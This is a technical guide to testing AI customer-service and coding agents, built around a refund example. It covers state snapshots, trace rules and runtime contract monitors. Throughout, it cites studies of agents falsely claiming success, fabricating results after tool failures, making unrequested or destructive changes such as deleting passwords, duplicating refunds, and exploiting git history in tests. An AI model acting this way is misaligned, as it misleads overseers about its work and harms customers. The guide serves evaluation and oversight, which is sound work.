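Vendor documentation explains what a criterion does but doesn't establish how accurate it is. AWS's *Third-party evaluators* states that the built-in evaluators are "tested and benchmarked" but gives no error rates. AWS makes no claims about the quality of the evaluators it hosts from two open-source libraries, DeepEval and AutoEval. The documentation can therefore show whether a model judge receives the evidence of a fault, but how often judges act on that evidence has to be measured.

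**The agent refunds the wrong order.** Suppose customer 208 asks for a refund on the kettle, order 4417, but the agent looks up and refunds order 4471, a 40-dollar toaster the same customer bought. Every tool call succeeds. ADK's tool trajectory, Agent Framework's argument match and, for a single step, Flow's argument evaluator will fail the run because they compare arguments with a reference. AgentCore's trajectory matchers will pass it because they compare only tool names, and the agent called the right four tools in the right order.

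Word overlap is likely to pass it too. If you change the amount and the order number in "Your refund of 64 dollars for order 4417 is on its way", ten of the twelve words still match, for a score of 0.83.

AgentCore's tool parameter judge and Agent Framework's tool call accuracy judge could notice without a reference that the customer wrote 4417 and the agent used 4471. A stranger's order number is harder to catch if the customer supplies it, because the argument matches the request. The only sign of trouble is that `find_order` returns an owner other than customer 208. The prompt contains no rule about ownership, so a judge would have to check it without being told to.

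**The agent refunds without confirmation.** The right customer gets the right amount, and the agent calls the same tools with the same arguments as in the good run, but the timing differs. In the good run, the agent calls `find_order` and `check_identity` after the request, and `issue_refund` and `send_message` after the customer confirms. In the bad run, it makes all four calls after the request, before the script's "Yes, please".

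ADK compares tool calls turn by turn, so it fails the bad run. AgentCore compares the sequence of tool calls across the whole conversation, which is identical in both runs, so even its strictest matcher passes the bad run. In its simplest form, Agent Framework runs the agent once for each request, with no second turn. The good agent asks for confirmation and stops there, so a check that the agent called `issue_refund` fails the good agent and passes the one that issues the refund without asking.

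The confirmation rule is in the prompt, so AgentCore's instruction-following evaluator and Agent Framework's task adherence evaluator could both catch the breach if the trace includes the system prompt. Google's generated rubrics could catch it too. A judge that scores helpfulness or goal success is less likely to flag it, since the customer wanted a refund and got one.

**The agent claims a refund that does not exist.** If the agent never called `issue_refund`, any check with a list of expected tools will catch the error. If it made the call but the payment service timed out, those checks will pass, because they cover the call and not its result. Flow's tool output evaluator covers the result. Google's Agent Platform has a simulator that can reproduce this kind of failure by intercepting a tool call and returning an error or a delay.

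ADK's hallucination criterion could also catch the timeout. It splits the agent's reply into sentences, asks a judge whether the instructions, request and tool results support each one, and reports the share of sentences with no problem. It can miss the false promise in two ways. By default, it grades only the final reply, but the refund agent makes the promise in the text it passes to `send_message`. Even if the agent repeats the promise in a five-sentence reply, the reply scores 0.8 when the other four sentences have no problem, which is just enough to pass under Google's sample configuration.

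In the last case, `issue_refund` returns "processed" but the refunds table has no new row. The trace is then the same as that of a good run, and every criterion in the table relies on the trace alone. Jinno's trial of AgentCore includes an example. The sample help-desk agent's `create_ticket` tool is a stand-in that always reports that ticket TKT-3001 now exists but stores nothing, so looking up the ticket with the agent's `lookup_ticket` tool would return a "not found" error. Goal success and faithfulness still averaged 1.0 over all 13 conversations. For the conversation that asked for a new ticket, the helpfulness judge gave 1.0 and the label "Above And Beyond", and counted the ticket among the agent's accomplishments.

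The missing ticket is not a fault in the agent, because Jinno was demonstrating the service, but the judges would have received the same text if a real ticket system had lost the ticket. Google's Task Success metric has a similar weakness. Part of its evidence is "confirmations in the agent's responses", and an agent can mistakenly confirm a payment that was never made. AgentCore lets a team write an evaluator as code that calls outside systems, which could check the refunds table for the missing row. AWS classes this as a custom evaluator, so the shop would have to build it.

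## Check the outcome and what else changed

Comparing the refunds table before and after a run can reveal a refund that appears in the trace but not in the table, as well as changes that nobody requested. This check needs no stored answer, only permission to read the systems that the agent can change.

### How to compare the two states

The procedure has five steps:

1. Reset the test systems to a known state, in which order 4417 exists and the refunds table is empty.
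2. Copy every table that the agent could change. This copy is the first snapshot.
3. Run the agent.
4. Take a second snapshot.
5. Compute the difference.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses this procedure to test agents on copies of Slack, Google Calendar and two other office services. Its code matches rows by primary key, the value that identifies a row. If a key is only in the second snapshot, the row was added, and if it is only in the first, the row was deleted. If the key is in both but the contents differ, the row was modified. Some fields, such as the time of the last update, differ after every run, so the tester lists them for the code to ignore.

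The reset has to be complete. On some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history of earlier runs. *Planarian* (2026) saves and restores the local and remote state of an agent's environment together because the two have to stay consistent. If the shop restored its database but not its simulated payment service, the next run would start with a payment that has no row in the refunds table.

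Some systems take a while to show a new record, and *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* warns that a check made too early will treat a successful action as a failure. The shop should therefore keep rereading the table for a fixed period before it reports a refund as missing.

Other programs may also change records during the run. A simple control is to go through the steps once without the agent and note what changes on its own, such as delivery dates that a nightly job updates.

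An empty difference means only that nothing changed in the parts the snapshot covers. *VeriEvolve* (2026) lists the gaps in its own snapshots. Its copies of PostgreSQL databases leave out some kinds of object and parts of large tables, and linked views in the note-taking service Notion can hide part of the state.

### Three questions about the difference

The table shows the refund workflow before a run and after four possible runs. In each run, customer 208 asks for a refund on the kettle, order 4417.

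| | Refunds table | Sent messages | What the agent told the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each run | Empty | None | – |
| After the good run | Order 4417, 64 dollars | One, to customer 208 | It refunded 64 dollars for order 4417 |
| After a lost refund | Empty | One, to customer 208 | It refunded 64 dollars for order 4417 |
| After a double refund | Order 4417, 64 dollars, twice | One, to customer 208 | It refunded 64 dollars for order 4417 |
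| After an extra refund | Order 4417, 64 dollars; order 4471, 40 dollars | One, to customer 208 | It refunded both orders |

*Did every change that the agent claims occur?* In the lost refund example, one did not. Detecting this automatically requires a machine-readable record of the agent's claims. Successful tool calls are one source. Every `issue_refund` call that returned "processed" should have a row with the same order number and amount. But if the call timed out and the agent promised the refund anyway, the claim appears only in the agent's message.

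The shop could solve this by making the agent end each run with a call that lists its changes. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a set of robot tasks, similarly has the agent state in its last call whether it succeeded. For three agent set-ups, 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of failed attempts ended with a false claim of success. The benchmark counts missing claims separately, because a run that hits its budget limit may end before the agent can make one.

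*Did anything change that the agent did not report?* The double refund happens when `issue_refund` moves the money but times out before replying, so the agent tries again. The agent tells the customer about one refund, but the difference contains two. *Agentic AI Reliability* (Vudathala, 2026) includes committing the same effect twice among the failures that a review of the final response can miss. To catch it, the check has to match each change to a separate claim, because otherwise a single claim could account for both refunds.

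*Did anything change outside the permitted scope?* Suppose the customer mentions that a toaster from another order is slow, and the agent refunds that too. The agent reports both refunds accurately, but the customer asked only for a refund on the kettle. A default scope rule can draw on the tool definitions and the request. A refund run may add rows to the refunds and messages tables, must not change or delete existing rows, and may refund only an order that the customer asked to have refunded. Code can check the last condition if the request gives the order number. If the shop adopts an ownership rule, the same check can cover refunds on another customer's order.

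A run that skips the customer's confirmation still passes all three questions, so the shop also needs checks on the trace.

### How often agents change too much

The clearest measurements come from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of permitted changes, and code compares the agent's changes with that list. The only change allowed outside the list is marking an email as read, if the agent also handles that email. In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models answered it but also posted an unrequested comment on a linked support ticket.

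Agents made changes outside the permitted list in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that reached their goal. The second figure includes runs of 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the correct response was to ask a question and change nothing. These tasks have no goal conditions, so the benchmark counts every run of them as reaching its goal. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

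People also sometimes disagree about the permitted scope. Three annotators judged 106 changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. On 28 of the changes, no clear majority said yes or no. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times. A team that adopts a default scope rule can expect a similar share of arguable cases.

Coding agents have more ways to overstep, because they can run any command. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four agents tested deleted the passwords. A check that covered only the removal of the rubbish would have passed them.

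A related benchmark, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), fails a run if it adds or deletes any file outside a declared set, a rule that needs almost no work for each task. *SNARE* combined this rule with searches for specific kinds of overreach and flagged 19.51% of 10,000 coding runs. Its method deliberately concentrates on the situations that cause the most trouble, so this figure is not an estimate of everyday behaviour. The default rule covers only additions and deletions, so a team that wants to catch unwanted edits has to compare file contents as well.

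Telling an agent what it may change helps a great deal. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. The agents made out-of-scope changes in 13, 54 and 24 tasks respectively. With a sentence added to each request stating whose objects the agent could change and where, none of them made out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks with the correct final state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

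In the study of overeager agents, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated the permitted scope, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the prompt left the scope out. If the shop's real prompt doesn't state the scope, its test prompt shouldn't either, or the test will make the agent look more careful than it is. The permitted scope belongs in the checking code, where the agent can't read it.

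### How common false success is and how to detect it

The first of the three questions tests for false success. Advani studied this in 9,876 public runs of τ²-bench by eight families of models. The benchmark compares the final state with the expected one, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani labelled a failed run a false success if its closing message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" but no admissions such as "I'm unable to", and an honest failure if it contained only admissions. There were 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, and the other 361 cases were unclear. A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

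False successes were therefore about 6% of all runs. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in its false successes it mostly used that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked, without checking that it had.

Advani also analysed AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, where the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes. Code can compare this record with the outcome without interpreting prose. The agent recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record. This is good evidence that false success is not an artefact of searching for phrases. The figure is a poor guide to the rate in a current product, because the models date from around 2024 and it covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. The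 other two never record a failure.

A model judge can look for false successes by reading the trace instead of the state, but a simple statistical classifier did better in Advani's tests. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts and measured each with AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success. Guessing scores 0.5. The best judge scored 0.64, since judges tend to treat confident wording as evidence. The classifier, which learns from labelled runs which words and word pairs go with false success, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

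Advani also reports that reviewing the most suspicious 10% of runs finds 72% of the false successes when the classifier ranks the runs and 13% when the best judge does. This comparison overstates the classifier's advantage, because the published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs given to the classifier but about 45% of those given to the judge. When 45% of runs are false successes, reviewing 10% of runs can find at most 22% of them, even with a perfect judge. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so the classifier is probably still better.

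The classifier is also not a default check, because it needs labelled runs from the same kind of work. Its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. The shop would have to label its own runs by comparing the agent's claims with the refunds table, and once it can do that automatically, it doesn't need the classifier for those runs. The classifier is most useful for live traffic in systems that the team can't easily read, but even there, half of the runs it flagged at the 10% level were false alarms.

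Some agents claim success even when they have already received evidence of failure. In *RUIBench*, a fresh model shown only the last camera images the agent had received recognised the failure behind 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had made most of those claims without taking another look. In a separate comparison, telling the agent which of its actions had failed only reduced the share of failed runs that it claimed were complete from 87.5% to 81.2%.

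The refund agent is in a worse position because none of its four tools can read the refunds table. After a timeout, it cannot check whether the refund went through, so it can only honestly say that it doesn't know. A read-only `find_refund` tool would at least let it report the outcome accurately.

### What a person has to add

The difference can't show whether the customer wanted the change. If the agent refunds 32 dollars for the kettle and reports that amount, the run passes all three questions, even if the customer wanted a replacement.

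At minimum, a person has to add one expected end state per task. For the kettle, this is a single statement that the refunds table gains one row, for order 4417 and 64 dollars. Pysklo and colleagues write each statement as a type of change, a table, the required field values and a count. Under what they call a closed-world rule, a run fails if it makes any change that no statement covers, apart from changes to ignored fields. With this rule, the expected state for the kettle also has to include the sent message.

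For some tasks, the expected state is obvious. If a customer asks when the kettle will arrive, nothing should change except the sent messages. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) checked information requests this way and found unrequested writes in 9 of 465 runs with one agent design and 2 of 466 with another. In the clearest case, the task was to read an access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token.

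A check that accepts only one final state can be too strict. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the benchmark expected. If the shop would accept either a refund or a replacement, the task should list both.

### ThinkingBox-Bench

The method works on a large scale. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a benchmark of 507 tasks from retail, car insurance, travel, online banking and consulting. In one travel task, a customer wants a quiet hotel room. At the start, the booking has no special requests and a support ticket is open. At the end, the booking must contain the request and the ticket must be marked solved, with the right resolution. A simulated user has the booking reference but gives it only if the agent asks.

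Each run gets its own newly started tool servers, loaded with the same records. The software that manages the run uses three tools hidden from the agent to load the records, collect the results and shut the servers down. A test can then compare a hash of the final database (a short code computed from all its contents) with the hash of the expected one. This catches unwanted changes as well as missing ones, but a mismatch doesn't show which record is wrong. For the few requirements that no database field can hold, the test uses a model to judge a narrow question, such as whether the reply says that a quiet room is subject to availability.

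Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on every task, more than 120,000 runs in all. The best, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 65.36% of runs, and the worst, Mistral-Large-3, in 4.66%. Newer models have since replaced several of the 12, so the pattern across repeated runs is more informative than the ranking. GPT-5.4 passed 128 tasks in all 20 runs and 45 tasks in none. It passed the remaining 334 in some runs and failed them in others, so a single test could have given either result.

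Models with the same average can also differ in consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 both succeeded in about 38% of runs. Kimi passed 84% of the tasks at least once and Opus 70%, but Opus passed 13.8% of the tasks every time and Kimi only 3.2%. For a shop that issues refunds to real customers, the share of tasks passed every time is more relevant. Results also varied by type of business. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 70% of retail runs and 22% of car-insurance runs.

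Microsoft used the traces to explain the failures. On average across the models, 77.5% of failed runs contained a tool error or unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. In 12.1%, the agent made the wrong change, and in 2.5% it never attempted the change. The other 7.9% failed because of the reply. Checking the final state is therefore a good way to find failed runs, but a team will usually need the trace to fix the workflow.

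### The outcome in other kinds of workflow

In customer service, the outcome is usually recorded in a database, but the check has to be specific enough to catch a wrong result. Anthropic's sketch of a refund task includes a state check that the ticket is "resolved" and the refund is "processed". That check alone would also pass a refund for the wrong order.

In software development, the outcome is the state of the code, and version control already supplies the snapshots and the difference between them. In a worked example from an Anthropic course, the task is to add debugging logs to an insurer's website that shows customers the status of their claims. The agent starts from the code as it was before the insurer added the logs itself. The test file names the two folders that the agent may change and lists five checks. The tests must pass, the style checker must find no problems, and no line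 may disappear from the existing tests. The last two checks look for personal data in the logs.

In the example, someone shortening the agent's instruction file deletes a line that forbids logging whole responses, because other safeguards seem to cover it. The agent then logs a whole response, which includes a customer's name and phone number in a free-text field. The insurer's general privacy script passes the code because it checks only for fields tagged as personal data. The other privacy check runs the code with a made-up claim, finds the response in the log and fails the code.

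Most of this test would suit any code repository. Only the privacy checks depend on the insurer's own rules, although somebody has to choose the permitted folders for each task. An agent can get around the rule about existing tests by adding a line that skips a test. Comparing how many tests ran before and after the change would reveal this.

For a research workflow, the outcome is the report. Anthropic suggests checking that retrieved sources support its claims, that it covers the key facts and that its sources are authoritative. Code can do part of the first check without any preparation, by confirming that every cited page appears in the trace and that every quotation appears word for word on the page cited for it. A model or a person has to judge whether a page supports a paraphrased claim, and someone who knows the subject has to list the key facts.

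For agents that operate software by looking at the screen and clicking, a confirmation page is weaker evidence of the outcome than the record in the system behind it. Anthropic cites WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that checks whether an order exists in the shop's back-end system. *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents across phones, computers and smart-home devices, identifies a related mistake in which the agent presses "save" or "send" and declares the task complete without checking that the result was stored.

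The expected state may also change while such an agent works. In *EnvOS* (2026), a clinic's records changed after the agent had read them but before it booked. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when it received no further information, in 2 when reminded to check again, and in 15 when it saw the updated value. A check based on the original records would have passed the outdated bookings, so the expected state has to include any change made during the run.

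### When nobody can read the outcome

Some workflows leave almost nothing to compare. If an agent emails a customer advice on removing limescale from a kettle, the only change in the shop's systems is one sent message. No table records whether the advice was right or whether the customer followed it.

Default checks can still confirm that the agent sent exactly one message, to the customer who asked, and changed nothing else. Code can also compare any delivery date or price in the message with what the tools returned. A model judge or a person with the right knowledge needs to assess the quality of the advice.

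Other outcomes are recorded in systems the shop can't read, such as a damage claim that the agent files on a courier's website. For tests, the shop can replace the website with a stand-in that stores whatever the agent submits, and read the submission there. In live use, it can save the claim number and look up the claim's status the next day. It would learn of a failed claim late, but probably before the customer complains.

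## Check the order, arguments and limits of the run

Trace checks can catch faults that don't show in the outcome, such as a skipped confirmation. The confirmation rule is specific to the shop, but the eight rules below suit almost any workflow.

| Rule | Pseudocode | What it catches | How it raises false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run ends in a recognised state | `run.end in {done, declined, handed_over}` | A run that crashes or stops halfway | A proper ending that nobody listed |
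| Every call names a real tool and has valid arguments | `call.tool in tools and valid(call.args, schema[call.tool])` | An invented tool, a missing amount | A malformed call that the agent corrects at once |
| Every identifier has a source | `id in user_messages or id in earlier_results` | An order number that the agent made up | "Order forty-four seventeen", which the agent correctly turns into 4417 |
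| No tool error goes ignored | `if call.error: later_success(call) or run.end != done` | A refund promised after a timeout | An error that the agent got around with another tool |
| No call keeps repeating | `count(same tool, args, result) <= 3` | An agent going in circles | An agent waiting for a slow service |
| An irreversible action happens at most once per request | `distinct_keys(issue_refund, order) <= 1` | A double refund | Two partial refunds that the customer agreed to |
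| The run stays within budget | `steps <= S and tokens <= T and seconds <= D and cost <= C` | A runaway run | An unusually long but genuine request |
| The agent used the required tool | `if reports_refund: "issue_refund" in calls` | A refund that the agent only talked about | A reminder of a refund from last week |

Most of these rules need only the shop's tool definitions and traces, but someone has to specify which tools have irreversible effects and which tools a request requires.

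### Endings and tool calls

The code that runs the agent usually determines how a run can end. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent with four endings: it calls a completion tool and reports success or failure, it replies without calling a tool, it fails three times in a row to recover from an error, or it reaches the step limit. In the refund workflow, a plain reply may mean that the agent has finished or that it is asking for confirmation, and a completion tool lets the check tell the two apart.

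A schema check covers tool names and argument formats, but a correctly formatted argument can still make a call impossible to carry out. *StateMirror* (2026) checks a coding agent's calls before they execute. In one example, the agent passes "100" where a search tool expects a file name, and the check finds no file with that name in the file system.

### Where identifiers come from

In the good run, order 4417 comes from the customer's request and customer 208 comes from the result of `find_order`. If the agent looks up order 4471 instead, that number appears nowhere earlier in the trace, so the identifier rule catches the mistake without a stored answer. The rule doesn't catch the problem if the customer supplies someone else's order number.

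The rule can be too strict. *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, has a model reject any argument that does not appear word for word in the allowed sources, even an "obvious" one. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, accepts several values that this check would reject, such as the airport code ORD when the caller said "Chicago O'Hare".

A reasonable compromise is to apply the strict rule only to arguments that determine whom or what a call affects, such as an email's recipient but not its body. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) calls these arguments authority-bearing. Identifying them automatically is unreliable. On 150 arguments from six outside connectors, the paper's method missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. For the refund tools, a person can mark them in a minute because they are only order numbers and customer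 numbers.

### Errors that the agent ignores

Agents handle explicit errors better than silent ones. In 1,920 trials with six models, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated a failure as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a well-formed wrong value. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents made up a value in at most 1.2% of cases after an explicit error, and in up to 46.5% when the status was "ok" but the result contained nothing usable. A check that looks only for error flags therefore covers the cases that agents already handle best. The check should also treat empty results and results that break the output schema as errors.

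Incomplete data is harder to detect. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) planned one tool fault for each of 2,100 runs by four agents. Overall, 17.3% of the runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact, but this rose to 38.3% when the tool returned only part of the data. In one example, the agent received half of the rows and reported revenue of $32,000, when the right answer was $48,750. Code that recomputed the total from those rows would also get $32,000. It would need the table's row count to detect that rows were missing.

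Kaynar and colleagues also tried having a model judge whether final answers were fabricated. Its 118 objections included 39 to correct answers and 46 to wrong ones. A later version used code to look for the answer's main values in the tool results and a stronger model to supervise the agent's steps. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%.

Warning an agent that a result looks suspicious may not be enough to prevent a wrong answer. In tests described in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time without a warning and 70.1% with one. Adding a short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" to the warning cut the rate to 18.2%.

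### Repeated calls

A repeated call is suspicious only if it returns nothing new. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as the same tool call with the same arguments and the same result as before. Under this definition, an agent that calls `find_order` until the delivery status changes may be looping while it waits, but the call that returns the new status does not count as a loop.

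Across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Looping is a warning sign, but about two in five looping runs succeeded. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted only the third and later attempts at the same action in the same state. Of 159 runs with such repeats, 24 succeeded, so a rule that marked all of them as failures would be wrong 15% of the time.

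The coding agent OpenHands reports itself stuck after four identical actions and results in a row, according to Chen and colleagues. The terminal agent described above compares each call with the last 20 and reacts within three repetitions, whether or not the results match. Neither rule would catch an agent that rewords the same search. *CARE-PO* (2026) catches rewording by comparing the sets of words in two calls. It treats the calls as repeats if they use the same tool and overlap by at least 80% in their arguments and 90% in their results.

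The repeat rule works better as a warning than as a reason to fail a run. Retrying can be a good sign. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. Blocking repeats also did little to help in a test by Chen and colleagues. When they refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, a small model's success rate went from 25.1% to 25.3%.

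### Actions that must happen only once

Even one duplicate payment is too many. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied duplicate actions in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email and similar work. When a service carried out a request but its reply never arrived, the six strongest models usually checked what had happened before trying again, and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. But when the original request was still on its way, their checks found nothing, so they tried again and duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Across the study, agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

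More careful checking cannot solve the problem of a delayed request. Li proves this by comparing a request that never arrives with one that arrives after the agent has stopped waiting. The agent sees the same thing in both cases until the delayed request arrives, so an agent that always retries the lost request also retries the delayed one. A `find_refund` tool would therefore help the shop with lost replies but not with slow payments.

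The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent sends with a request and reuses when it retries. The service carries out at most one request per key. When every action accepted a key, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining ones came from agents that left the key out of the first request or changed it on the retry.

For this reason, the rule in the table counts distinct keys, not calls. Two calls with the same key are a safe retry. The rule misses a single call that the network delivers twice, because the trace then contains one call while the refunds table contains two rows. Comparing the refunds table before and after the run covers that case.

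### Tools that the agent should have used

An agent can stop using its tools without causing an error. Moore (2026), in *Regression Tests for kagent Agents with agentevals*, describes the result as a confident answer from the model's memory that looks fine to the user. The check is a simple search of the trace for tool calls. *ToolFailBench* (2026) applies it to 750 tasks that need a tool, and adds 250 that don't, because a test with only the first kind would reward an agent for calling tools every time. In the shop example, a question such as "How long do refunds take?" needs no tool if the prompt contains the answer.

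### Set budgets from past runs

The easiest way for the shop to set limits is to record the steps, tokens, time and cost of each saved run that passed its other checks. If the next run comes from the same mix of requests, the chance that it exceeds the highest value from n earlier runs is at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 saved runs, a limit at the highest value would stop no more than about one healthy run in 100.

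That is still too many for a shop with thousands of customers, so the limit needs a margin. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that repeated runs of the same coding task had a typical spread in cost of a factor of 1.34. If costs are log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), about two-thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount, and about one in 1,000 costs more than 2.5 times that amount. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive run of a problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. This roughly fits the ratio of about 1.8 that a spread of 1.34 implies for four runs.

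Real costs can have longer tails. The first of these papers cites a study in which identical repeats differed by up to a factor of 30. Runs also vary more across different requests than across repeats of one request, so a limit for live traffic has to be looser than a limit for a single test task. Suppose the shop's 99 good runs used between 4 and 9 tool calls. The shop could flag a run for review at 10 calls and stop it at 25.

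Tight limits cut off useful work. *TokenCast* (2026) replayed 288 coding runs with limits set between the 30th and 90th percentiles of recorded token use. Even a fixed cap at the 90th percentile stops about one run in ten. The shop should also avoid halting a run between `issue_refund` and `send_message`, which would leave the customer with a refund and no explanation.

Step limits must cover model calls as well as tool calls. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and found 68 potentially endless loops in 47 of them, all without a firm limit on the repeated path. In one loop, the program keeps calling the model for a plan until it can parse the reply, so a counter of tool calls would stay at zero.

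### Behaviour contracts

The general rules don't cover matters specific to one workflow, such as refunds. A *behaviour contract* adds the workflow's own rules in a form that can be used to decide whether a run was acceptable. The contracts of Bhardwaj and colleagues include preconditions, which must hold at the start; invariants, which must hold throughout; limits on the agent's authority; and instructions for recovery.

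Invariants are either hard or soft. A single violation of a hard invariant breaches the contract, but the agent may repair a soft violation within a set number of steps. The framework requires a probability of at least p that the agent never violates a hard invariant. It also requires a probability of at least p that the agent recovers within k steps whenever the share of soft invariants it satisfies falls below 1 − δ. In the shop, paying 150 dollars without approval would violate a hard invariant, while leaving the order number out of a message would violate a soft one, which the agent could fix in its next message.

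Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a contract with five parts, b = (C, I, A, V, G):

| Part | Meaning | In the refund workflow |
|---|---|---|
| C | Context and preconditions | The caller's authority and the order record |
| I | Input domain | Requests for refunds |
| A | Acceptable outcomes | A refund, a justified refusal or a handover to a supervisor |
| V | Verdict | Code checks, with a model judge for what code can't decide |
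| G | Operating envelope | Limits on time, tokens, calls and cost, plus absolute prohibitions |

The contract allows a class of acceptable outcomes and does not require one particular reply or sequence of calls. The verdict can be "Pass", "Fail" or "Indeterminate". For safety rules, an indeterminate verdict counts as a failure. For quality rules, the team leaves it out of the pass rate and reports it separately.

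Song also requires the workflow to distinguish a search that found nothing from a search that failed. The agent can say that order 4417 does not exist if `find_order` reports this, but not if the call times out. Song shows the difference with a small program that allocates electrical power between two sites. The ordinary version treats a missing record as zero capacity and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts, while the contract version reports insufficient evidence.

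That demonstration does not use a language model. In Song's other example, a prompt edit raises an agent's overall pass rate from 91.0% to 93.5% but lets through three reviews containing personal data. Song invented these numbers to show the danger of relying on an average. The paper presents a design but does not measure how well such contracts work with a real agent.

### A state machine for the refund rule

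Preconditions and limits are easy to check, but "check identity and obtain confirmation before `issue_refund`" depends on what has already happened. A state machine is a small program that remembers this. It starts in one state and moves to another when certain events occur:

| Current state | Identity matches | Customer confirms | Agent calls `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Identity checked | Confirmed | Breach |
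| Identity checked | No change | Ready | Breach |
| Confirmed | Ready | No change | Breach |
| Ready | No change | No change | Identity checked |
| Breach | No change | No change | No change |

All other events leave the state unchanged. The identity check and the confirmation may come in either order. A refund uses up the confirmation, so a second refund needs a new confirmation unless it is a retry with the same idempotency key.

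Here is the machine applied to the good run and to a run in which the agent pays too early:

| Good run | State afterwards | Bad run | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_order` returns order 4417 | Start | `find_order` returns order 4417 | Start |
| `check_identity` returns a match | Identity checked | `check_identity` returns a match | Identity checked |
| Customer confirms | Ready | Agent calls `issue_refund` | Breach |
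| Agent calls `issue_refund` | Identity checked | Agent calls `send_message` | Breach |
| Agent calls `send_message` | Identity checked | Customer says "Yes, please" | Breach |

The check is weakest at recognising a confirmation, because a search for "yes" would accept "Yes, it arrived broken". The confirmation button suggested earlier would give the machine a clear event. It could also record the order and amount the customer accepted, to compare with the payment.

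### Stop a call or score a finished run

A state machine can check a saved trace, or it can check each call before the tool executes. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) use the same contracts for both in a system called ContrAgent. Each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings, such as that the policy service is working, with a guarantee about the agent's behaviour, which makes it possible to distinguish an agent's mistake from a fault elsewhere.

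The contracts use temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences. For example, (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund means that no refund happens until a check has happened, or that no refund ever happens. A language model can draft the formulas from a policy document, and people review them. Software then converts each formula into a checker that works like the state machine above and runs without a language model.

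Xiao and colleagues tested blocking on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven fields. Its procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. They ran an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks per field.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
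| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 68% of permitted ones. Prompting alone blocked 45%.

ContrAgent performed less well on recorded runs. It wrongly flagged under 1% of safe traces for 19 of 23 models, but it caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe ones, mainly because its contracts did not cover the rest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it caught 54.7% of 95 unsafe traces. At that rate, it would have blocked about 69% of the forbidden tasks in the live test, not 98%. A team should therefore use its own traces to measure what its contracts miss.

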